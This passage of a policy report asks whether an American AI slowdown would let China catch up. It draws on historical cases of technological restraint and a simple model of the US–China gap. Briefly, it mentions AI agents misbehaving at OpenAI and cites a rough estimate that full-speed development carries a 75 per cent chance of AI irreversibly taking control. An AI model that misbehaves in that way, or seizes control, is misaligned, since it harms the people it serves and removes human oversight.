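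In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Layer Cake test of August 1953 would have alarmed the United States into a crash programme, and the Soviet bomb would still have arrived in November 1955. If the American programme had taken as long as the real one, the United States would have tested its own bomb in April 1956, and York thought better computers would have made it somewhat quicker. A gap of five months or less would hardly have mattered, because turning a prototype into a large stockpile takes years and the United States had more factories. The United States would also have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb in the meantime.

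York's dates are one expert's guesses, but the history best fits the prediction that a follower would continue more slowly, rather than stop or carry on unchanged. York's worst case assumes that the United States would detect the Soviet test immediately and have time to respond. A government that had slowed its AI companies might get no such warning.

### Biological weapons, 1969–1992

*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) reports that both the United States and the Soviet Union had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon unconditionally renounced the American weapons. Officials had concluded that germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use to a country with nuclear weapons, and that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass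 destruction. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspection system.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme as it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It calls the result by far the largest programme of its kind. *Biological Weapons in Soviet Union*, summarising Zilinskas (2016), dates the secret decision to 1969–71. The aim was to use genetic engineering to create new strains of bacteria and viruses. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines.

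Anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, 20 years after the treaty.

Nixon's decision clearly did not persuade Moscow to stop, but there is less evidence that it caused the expansion. Soviet biologists were telling their leaders that the country had fallen behind in genetics, which was a reason to expand the programme regardless of Nixon's decision. Many people in the Soviet programme also thought the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed this. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued that Washington had encouraged the belief by using double agents to feed Moscow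 false reports about secret American weapons work.

Britain had ended its offensive programme in the 1950s, and most members of the treaty seem to have complied, though Iraq and South Africa later worked on biological weapons. But the country whose restraint mattered most to the United States cheated on the largest scale. The damage to American security was limited because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, much as Oppenheimer's committee had argued about the hydrogen bomb.

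### Supersonic airliners, 1971–2003

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. President Kennedy responded in 1963 with an American programme, and Boeing designed a larger and faster aircraft, mostly at the government's expense. The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on the last day of 1968, and Concorde followed in March 1969. Boeing had not finished a prototype when the Senate voted 51 to 46 in March 1971 to stop paying for it. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Supporters warned that the United States would lose its lead in aviation.

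The supporters were right that other countries would continue. But the Tu-144 carried passengers for only seven months, in 1977 and 1978. Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France. Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than a jumbo jet, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, before that year's oil crisis. The United States also banned civil supersonic flights over land that year, which ruled out many profitable routes. American companies continued to dominate the market for airliners with slower aircraft such as the Boeing 747.

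A country can therefore drop out of a race, watch its rivals finish and lose very little. However, the United States was already behind when it dropped out, so the case can't show how followers manage without a leader to learn from. Concorde also needed American airports and airlines to succeed, while Chinese AI companies have a huge market at home.

### Embryonic stem cells, 2001–2009

In 1998 James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. The method destroys an embryo. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money for this research could be spent only on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep multiplying in a laboratory. Companies, charities and states could still pay for work on new lines, and California's voters approved $3 billion for stem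 cell research in 2004. President Obama lifted the federal restriction in 2009.

Other governments saw an opportunity. Britain had changed its rules in early 2001 to allow the research, and later opened a public bank of cell lines. Singapore built a large biomedical campus and recruited foreign scientists, including Alan Colman, who had worked on the cloning of Dolly the sheep. South Korea generously supported Hwang Woo-suk, who claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. Investigators then found that Hwang had fabricated the results, so South Korea's lead was smaller than it had seemed.

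Several researchers have measured the effects by counting papers and citations. In 2006 Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick reported that the American share of papers on human embryonic stem cells had fallen from about a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004. The field was still tiny, so a few laboratories could have changed these shares a lot. In 2008 Aaron Levine compared countries' output in this field with their output in related ones. The United States had produced less than its general strength in biology would predict, while Britain, Singapore and some others had produced more than expected.

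A 2012 study by Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern is better evidence of cause and effect, because it compared the change in American stem cell research with changes abroad and in similar fields that the policy did not affect. American output was 35 to 40 per cent below the level they would have expected. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. It then shrank as researchers at leading American universities found other funding and Americans worked more with foreign partners.

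The policy therefore slowed American research, but there is no sign that it slowed research elsewhere. Thomson had published the method, and a competent laboratory could use it without much expensive equipment. The case shows that partial restrictions can shift research abroad, although the shift was neither large nor lasting. In 2006 and 2007, Japanese and American scientists found ways to make similar cells from adult tissue, which made the restricted work less important.

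### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

In the early 1970s, biologists in California learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. One of them, Paul Berg, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium, but postponed the experiment when colleagues pointed out that the virus caused tumours in rodents. In July 1974, Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

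Researchers abroad largely complied with the pause. Britain's Medical Research Council told its scientists to observe it, and a government working party began studying the risks. In February 1975 about 140 scientists from more than a dozen countries, including the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. Nobody has documented a breach of the pause by a civilian laboratory.

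Complying with the pause was fairly easy. It lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, and the few laboratories able to do them knew each other well. No industry yet depended on the method. Scientists abroad read the same research and had the same reasons to worry about their own staff and neighbours.

The rules caused more trouble once money was involved. In 1978 a Harvard team racing to make human insulin in bacteria took its experiment to Porton Down, a British military research site, because American rules required a level of containment it could not get at home. It lost the race to Genentech, a Californian company that had built the insulin gene from chemicals and so avoided the strictest rules. The United States kept its lead in biotechnology despite the pause.

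The public record also leaves out the Soviet military. While Soviet scientists were discussing safety at Asilomar, the secret Soviet weapons programme was preparing to use genetic engineering to develop weapons, the use that biologists elsewhere feared most.

### Comparing the cases

The ratings in this table are rough judgements of how each technology looked to the countries deciding whether to continue, which was sometimes very different from how it turned out.

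| Case | Military value | Commercial value | Cost | Secrecy | Dependence on the leader's knowledge | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Very high | None | Very high | High, but others could detect tests | Moderate | The Soviet Union followed each American step |
| Biological weapons | High in Moscow, low in Washington | None | Moderate | Very high | Low for weapons, high for genetics | The Soviet Union expanded its programme |
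| Supersonic airliners | Low | High at first, then low | Very high | Low | Low | Rivals finished their aircraft, then gave up |
| Embryonic stem cells | None | Uncertain | Low | Low | High until Thomson published the method | Several countries increased research |
| Recombinant DNA | Possible | Potentially high | Low | Low, except in Soviet military work | High at first, but methods were public | Civilian researchers paused too |

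The American example alone changed little in any of these cases. The best predictor of whether other countries followed is whether people there shared the leader's reason for holding back. Foreign biologists shared Berg's fear of an accident and joined the pause. Britain and Singapore did not share Bush's objection to destroying embryos, and the Soviet government neither agreed that biological weapons were useless nor trusted the Americans to give them up.

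Supersonic airliners fit this pattern less well. Britain had serious doubts about Concorde's cost from 1964, but its treaty with France had no exit clause, and national pride was at stake. A government can keep a project going even when it shares the doubts of a country that gave up.

Soviet leaders wanted the hydrogen bomb largely because the Americans were going to have one, so American restraint might have reduced their interest even if they had not shared Oppenheimer's moral objections. Holloway describes their attitude as "They have this, we must have this." However, the Soviets later expanded their biological weapons programme after the Americans had publicly ended theirs, which is a reason to be cautious about this conclusion.

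Nixon ended only biological weapons work, and Soviet weapons scientists could still read the discoveries in genetics that American and European universities published. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that followers slow down when they have less to copy. Bush's policy similarly left Thomson's method in print and much American stem cell research under way. None of the five cases shows what happens to followers when a leader stops producing most of the knowledge they use, as would happen in a long halt in American AI research. York's estimate of a two- or three-year delay comes closest to an answer, but it was for a case of restraint that he imagined.

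Frontier AI has something in common with every case. Like the hydrogen bomb, it is expensive and militarily important, two countries dominate it, and each American success shows others what is possible. But hydrogen bombs had no consumer market, whereas Chinese AI companies would still have to satisfy customers if the Americans slowed down. AI development also has no equivalent of a nuclear test that foreign instruments can detect.

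AI is more like biological weapons in that compliance is hard to check. The same biological laboratory can do civilian or military work and look much the same from outside. But frontier AI developers need large data centres, which are harder to hide than fermentation tanks. AI resembles supersonic airliners in that companies are spending enormous sums without knowing whether they will recover them, although AI already has far more paying users than Concorde ever did.

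Stem cell research is a useful comparison for a slowdown that leaves some developers free to continue, because researchers and investors looked for ways round the restriction. However, advanced AI development would be harder to move abroad, because it needs hundreds of thousands of scarce chips, which a stem cell laboratory in Singapore did not. AI resembles recombinant DNA research in that some of the people closest to the work have asked for a pause, and only a few organisations can do the work. But AI companies would lose revenue in a pause, whereas the scientists in 1974 gave up several months of experiments. Many Chinese officials also regard AI as an ordinary industrial technology, and a slowdown would be more likely to spread to China if they came to fear the same accidents as Amodei does.

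### Technologies that nobody built

These cases are famous, and famous cases are a poor sample. Historians are more likely to notice a country that breaks a ban or overtakes a cautious rival than one that quietly decides not to start a programme, which may leave only a few memos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui became known around the world for creating the first gene-edited babies, while the many laboratories that had similar tools and did not try attracted no attention.

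Restraint can look much less successful than it was if historians are more likely to write about its failures than its successes. Suppose governments or scientists tried to hold back 100 technologies and succeeded with half of them. If historians wrote about 90 per cent of the failures but only 20 per cent of the successes, a reader would find 45 failures and ten successes, and would conclude that restraint works about 18 per cent of the time.

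The legal scholar Matthijs Maas similarly argues, in an essay quoted in *List #1*, that people probably underestimate how often restraint happens or misread the reasons for it, because undeployed technologies are hard to study. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in the 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people often treat technologies as inevitable even though societies have slowed or avoided many valuable ones. Her examples include human cloning, some kinds of medical research and nuclear power.

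AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists technologies that someone seemed to have a large incentive to develop but did not. One is geoengineering, such as cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet no country has done it on a large scale. Geoengineering is a weaker precedent for AI than its estimated value would imply, because most of the benefit would go to countries other than the one doing it, while a company with a better AI model can charge for it.

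Lists of this kind have the opposite bias, since their compilers are looking for restraint. They may include technologies that people avoided because they were too expensive or didn't work, which would show little about whether anyone can resist a technology that works. Some of the restraint may also be temporary. A list made in 1960 could have included supersonic airliners as a technology that nobody was building, but Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962.

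A better study would start with a list of technologies that experts at the time thought feasible and valuable, and trace what happened to each. Until someone does that on a large scale, the five cases can show how rivals sometimes respond, but not how often. Even if the cases were a random sample and rivals had held back in two of the five, the true share of cases in which rivals hold back could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent.

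## What different kinds of slowdown would do to the gap

None of these historical cases involved a leader that stopped producing most of the knowledge its followers used, so the effect of an American AI slowdown has to be estimated. The estimates suggest that the United States could slow down mildly, or for a few months, and stay ahead, but that China would probably catch up within about a year of a complete halt. For slowdowns between those extremes, the result depends mainly on how fast Chinese companies could advance if they had nothing left to copy.

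### An illustrative model

A simple model makes the dependence clearer. It is only illustrative, because nobody has measured two of its three quantities. The first is the leader's pace, g, which is 1 at normal speed, meaning one month of progress per month. The follower's unaided pace, a, is how fast it would advance using only its own research and chips. Spillovers, the knowledge and capability it gets from the leader without paying the full cost, add s for each month of the gap, because a follower that is further behind has more to learn. Each month, the gap changes by:

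g − a − s × gap

Suppose the gap has been steady at seven months, Epoch AI's average for China. At least three very different followers fit that description:

- An independent follower has a = 1 and s = 0, so it keeps up entirely by its own efforts.
- A partly dependent follower has a = 0.65 and s = 0.05, so spillovers supply 0.05 × 7, or 0.35, of its speed.
- A heavily dependent follower has a = 0.4 and s ≈ 0.086, so spillovers supply 0.6.

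All three advance at a speed of 1, so the present gap cannot show which of them China resembles.

If the leader's pace halves, the independent follower gains half a month every month and catches up after 14 months. The partly dependent follower gains just as quickly at first, because it still has seven months of the leader's work to learn from, but it slows down as the gap shrinks. After t months the gap is 10e^(−0.05t) − 3, which reaches zero at about 24 months. The heavily dependent follower never catches up. Its gap settles near 1.2 months, where its own pace of 0.4 plus spillovers of 0.1 equals the leader's 0.5.

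The follower overtakes only if its unaided pace, a, exceeds the slowed leader's pace, g. Spillovers shrink to zero as the gap closes, so a follower that has caught up advances only at a. If a is lower than g, the gap settles at (g − a)/s, where s is how much each unit of the gap adds to the follower's pace.

| Leader's new pace | Independent follower | Partly dependent follower | Heavily dependent follower |
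|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | Level after 28 months | Never level; gap settles at 2.0 months | Never level; gap settles at 4.1 months |
| Half | Level after 14 months | Level after 24 months | Never level; gap settles at 1.2 months |
| Halt | Level after 7 months | Level after 9 months | Level after 11 months |

If the United States halted AI development, any follower that can make progress alone would eventually overtake it. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up. If the gap is seven months, that implies China's unaided pace is roughly 0.3 times the normal American pace. An American industry working at half speed would then keep a lead of about two months.

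In the model, spillovers make followers faster, which may be wrong. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely. Perhaps Chinese companies can advance at the American pace on their own, and copying only reduces their lag from 13 or 14 months to seven. In that case, they would overtake a leader moving at half speed after 26 to 28 months, and a halted one after 13 or 14. The half-speed result is close to the model's result for a partly dependent follower, but the leader would stay ahead several months longer in a halt.

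### Limits on compute and research methods

ChinaTalk expects limits on American research to use up only part of the lead. The model gives the same result for mild limits, and for deeper ones if China is heavily dependent. But in the model, a long slowdown at half speed uses up the whole lead if China's unaided pace is faster than that.

Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute might let a leading American developer do research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, which gives a rough idea of that pace. The advantage in speed is smaller than the advantage in compute because adding experiments and AI researchers in parallel helps less and less. The two numbers fit a rule in which research speed grows with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9.

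By that rule, a company that halved its research compute would still work at about 70 per cent of its former speed. To fall to half speed, a company would have to cut its research compute by roughly three quarters. Parrack suggests that an American company could use twice as much compute for research as its Chinese counterpart and put the rest into safety and security. That would take about 57 per cent of the company's compute, and it would still do research about 1.4 times as fast as its counterpart.

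If an American developer is 1.9 times as fast, the Chinese developer's unaided pace is 1/1.9, or about 0.53, of the American pace. With spillovers set to keep the present gap at seven months, China would catch up with a leader working at half its normal speed after about 43 months, but a leader working at 55 per cent would stay ahead indefinitely. A small error in the 1.9 therefore changes whether China catches up. The 1.9 also measures only research speed, and capability grows partly because developers train larger models.

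Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies could not. In 2025 AI Futures Project imagined China putting 10 per cent of the world's AI compute into one project, while the leading American project had 15 to 20 per cent. The American project would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one and move 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. If it slowed to half speed and spillovers stayed the same, it would lose its lead in about 14 to 18 months instead of 43. Pooling on that scale would be difficult, but an American slowdown might give Beijing a reason to try.

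Another objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. AI Futures Project answers that the country could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. This would work, but slowly. With an unaided Chinese pace of 0.53, an American industry that returned to full speed after the two countries drew level would need about ten months to rebuild half of its seven-month lead. Estimates of the gap differ by several months, so it would be sensible to speed up well before the countries seemed level.

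Parrack also argues that pacing might not slow AI development overall, because racing causes setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Fewer accidents would be valuable, but a policy that didn't slow development would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

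The argument about theft is more persuasive. A lead of seven months is worth little if Chinese spies can copy the best model soon after an American company finishes it. Parrack and AI Futures Project both think that companies could use a slowdown to improve their security. The United States might then have a larger lead when models become really dangerous, even if its lead were smaller until then.

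The most flexible of AI Futures Project's proposals would limit risk instead of compute. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe, and the government would set a ceiling on that risk. In an example with deliberately rough numbers, full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes control, and the ceiling reduces this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The government could raise the ceiling if China sped up. In terms of the model, the leader's pace would depend on the gap, so the leader would slow down only as much as its lead allowed. The proposal requires good measurements of risk and Chinese progress, and AI Futures Project admits that companies would press the assessors to be lenient.

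The group would start aggressive pacing around when AI can fully automate programming, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Slowing down earlier could use up the lead before it is most useful, but it would also give officials practice.

### Delayed releases

If American companies kept developing models at full speed but waited longer to release them, followers would have fewer new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to preserve the true American lead and perhaps widen it.

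The public gap compares the best models that each country has released, while the true gap includes models that companies use only internally. Suppose American companies that used to release models immediately begin holding each one for six months, and that spillovers come only from released models. For the first six months, American companies release nothing new. The partly dependent follower narrows the public gap from seven months to 1.8 months, but it has less and less to learn from, so the true gap grows to 7.8 months. Once releases resume, with each model six months old, the public gap slowly returns to seven months and the true gap approaches 13.

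This is probably too favourable to the leader, because ideas also spread through conversation, hiring and theft. If only half of the spillovers came from released models, the true gap would settle at ten months and the public gap at four months. China would seem to have gained three months when it had actually fallen three months further behind.

Such an illusion could affect policy, since voters and most officials see only public models. scaling01 thinks something similar happened in July 2026, when Kimi K3 seemed to have almost caught up. A government that mistook the public gap for the true one might abandon a safety policy that wasn't hurting its position in the race with China.

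American officials could also overestimate their country's lead if Chinese companies delayed releasing models, and might then plan too long a slowdown. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that Chinese companies held models back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Beijing might hold models back again when a Chinese company builds one as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which one American think tank expects in February 2027.

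A government could combine a release delay with a slowdown, though the delay cannot replace the slowdown. Against the heavily dependent follower, adding a six-month release delay to a half-speed slowdown would raise the remaining true lead from 1.2 months to 4.2. The partly dependent follower would still catch up, because its unaided pace is faster than the slowed leader's. American companies would also lose some revenue, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

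Congress might not choose the combination that best protects the lead. *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a reply to Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, prompted a discussion of whether a pause passed for other political reasons would leave out export controls and limits on companies' internal use of AI. Without limits on internal use, a pause could do little more than delay releases. A commenter pointed out that Bernie Sanders's bill for a moratorium on data centres does include a ban on chip exports to countries without laws to protect people from AI.

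### AI that speeds up AI research

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. This suggests that the leader's normal pace is no longer constant. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

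On the main measurement, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, compared with 1.7 times in an earlier Anthropic document. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the new figure was higher because METR included unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Outsiders who saw only the released models would have underestimated the acceleration.

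This result is uncertain because the index uses tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Employees said in informal polls that the newest model made them 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight.

If only the leader speeds up, its lead should grow. If its pace doubles to 2 while the partly dependent follower's unaided pace stays at 0.65, the gap after a year would be 16 months of progress at the old pace instead of seven. The follower would be only about eight calendar months behind, because the leader would now make two months of old-pace progress every month.

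If AI progress in the United States speeds up first, a later slowdown might not shrink its lead. Dean Ball, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, says he has in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than it is today, according to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. A leader that slowed from 2 times today's pace to 1.5 times would still pull away from a follower that had not sped up.

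A limit on American research that is safe at first becomes unsafe once a follower also reaches the point where AI makes research much faster. Suppose a rule keeps strong models out of American research, cutting the leader's pace from 2 back to 1, while the partly dependent follower has no such rule. At first the gap stays at seven months. Once the follower's own models are good enough to double its unaided pace to 1.3, it begins to catch up, and it draws level about 15 months later.

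Chinese models can already help with some of this research. For example, scaling01 puts Kimi K3 level with Claude Fable 5 on KernelBench, a test of writing code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Such code makes experiments quicker and cheaper.

But the assumption that China's pace would double is pessimistic for the United States. AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, so a country with few chips should gain less from them. In its 2025 modelling, AI Futures Project found that increasing the supply of excellent researchers a thousandfold would speed up progress only 25-fold, because experiments would have to wait for compute.

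Secrecy might also delay followers. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details of the speed-up could provide "a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times. If the acceleration continues, a government will have less time to notice that a follower has crossed the threshold.

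### Six months, two years and ten years

The table shows results from the original model, without acceleration, when the leader's pace is halved for different lengths of time. The first part of each entry is the lead at the end, in months of progress at the old American pace. The second is how far the world's best AI model would then be behind where it would have been without a slowdown. In the model, if China takes the lead, American companies learn from Chinese ones at the same rate s.

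| Time at half speed | Independent follower | Partly dependent follower | Heavily dependent follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | US ahead by 4.0; frontier delayed by 3 | US ahead by 4.4; frontier delayed by 3 | US ahead by 4.7; frontier delayed by 3 |
| Two years | China ahead by 5.0; frontier delayed by 7 | Level; frontier delayed by 12 | US ahead by 1.9; frontier delayed by 12 |
| Ten years | China ahead by 53; frontier delayed by 7 | China ahead by 3.0; frontier delayed by 46 | US ahead by 1.2; frontier delayed by 60 |

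How much China depends on the United States hardly matters in a six-month slowdown, because the expected US lead would still be four to five months either way. A six-month halt would be riskier, leaving a lead of 1 to 2.3 months. If the lead were only four months at the start and China did not depend on the United States, China would overtake it before the halt ended.

If the United States worked at half speed for two years, the frontier would be delayed by a year, the lower end of what Amodei hopes to gain, but only if China depended at least partly on American work. An independent China would take the lead after 14 months and set the pace from then on, so the delay would never exceed seven months. AI Futures Project similarly thinks that an American slowdown that China didn't join could gain at most a year or so.

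A joint slowdown avoids that limit. AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China, *AI 2040: Plan A*, includes a shared pause of a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. The group thinks an international agreement could provide years, and perhaps decades, of extra time, though it would take longer to set up and need much stronger checks against cheating.

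The ten-year figures are the least realistic, because the United States would surely speed up long before China was 53 months ahead, and China's unaided pace would not stay constant. Suppose the heavily dependent follower's unaided pace starts at 0.4 but rises by 0.05 a year as it makes more chips and does more original research. It would then catch up with a half-speed leader after about 39 months, instead of staying behind forever. Heavy Chinese dependence on the United States today would therefore be a poor reason to expect an American lead to survive a decade of slow progress.

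A long slowdown may also end in a sudden jump in AI capability. AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave a large stock of chips that nobody was using to improve AI. If the agreement collapsed, companies could use them all for AI research at once, and capability might grow faster than it would have without the agreement.

### With and without chip controls

Parrack also considers the failure of export controls during a slowdown, which would raise China's unaided pace just as the American pace fell. AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that the controls made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. Without them, the same budget would buy 1.6 times as much compute, which by the square-root rule would make research about 1.3 times as fast. Using Parrack's figures, China's unaided pace would rise from 0.53 to 0.67, and China would catch up with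 a half-speed leader in about 20 months instead of 43.

That calculation assumes that Chinese companies would not increase their budgets. In a free global market, they might also buy chips that American companies no longer wanted. If the United States started with nine times as much AI compute as China and Chinese companies bought a tenth of the American compute, the ratio would fall to about 4.3. A rule that made American companies use most of their compute to serve customers would reduce this danger, because they would still need the chips.

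In 2025, AI Futures Project forecast that the length of the American lead would depend on how well the controls were enforced. It expected a slight lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if enforcement was poor, and a larger lead to last until 2035 or later if enforcement was strong. The forecast assumed no American slowdown, so a slowdown under poor enforcement would presumably erase the lead sooner.

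Tighter controls could give the United States more time for a slowdown. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, favours extending the lead over China partly for this reason, and partly to give Washington more leverage in negotiations. Chinese companies now rent about a third of the compute they can use to train their most advanced models. If the November rule ended all of this renting, the square-root rule implies that the partly dependent follower's unaided pace would fall from 0.65 to about 0.53. It would then need about 52 months to catch up with a half-speed leader, instead of 24. But the November rule will probably stop only some of the renting, and it gives China another reason to make its own chips, which would raise its unaided pace later.
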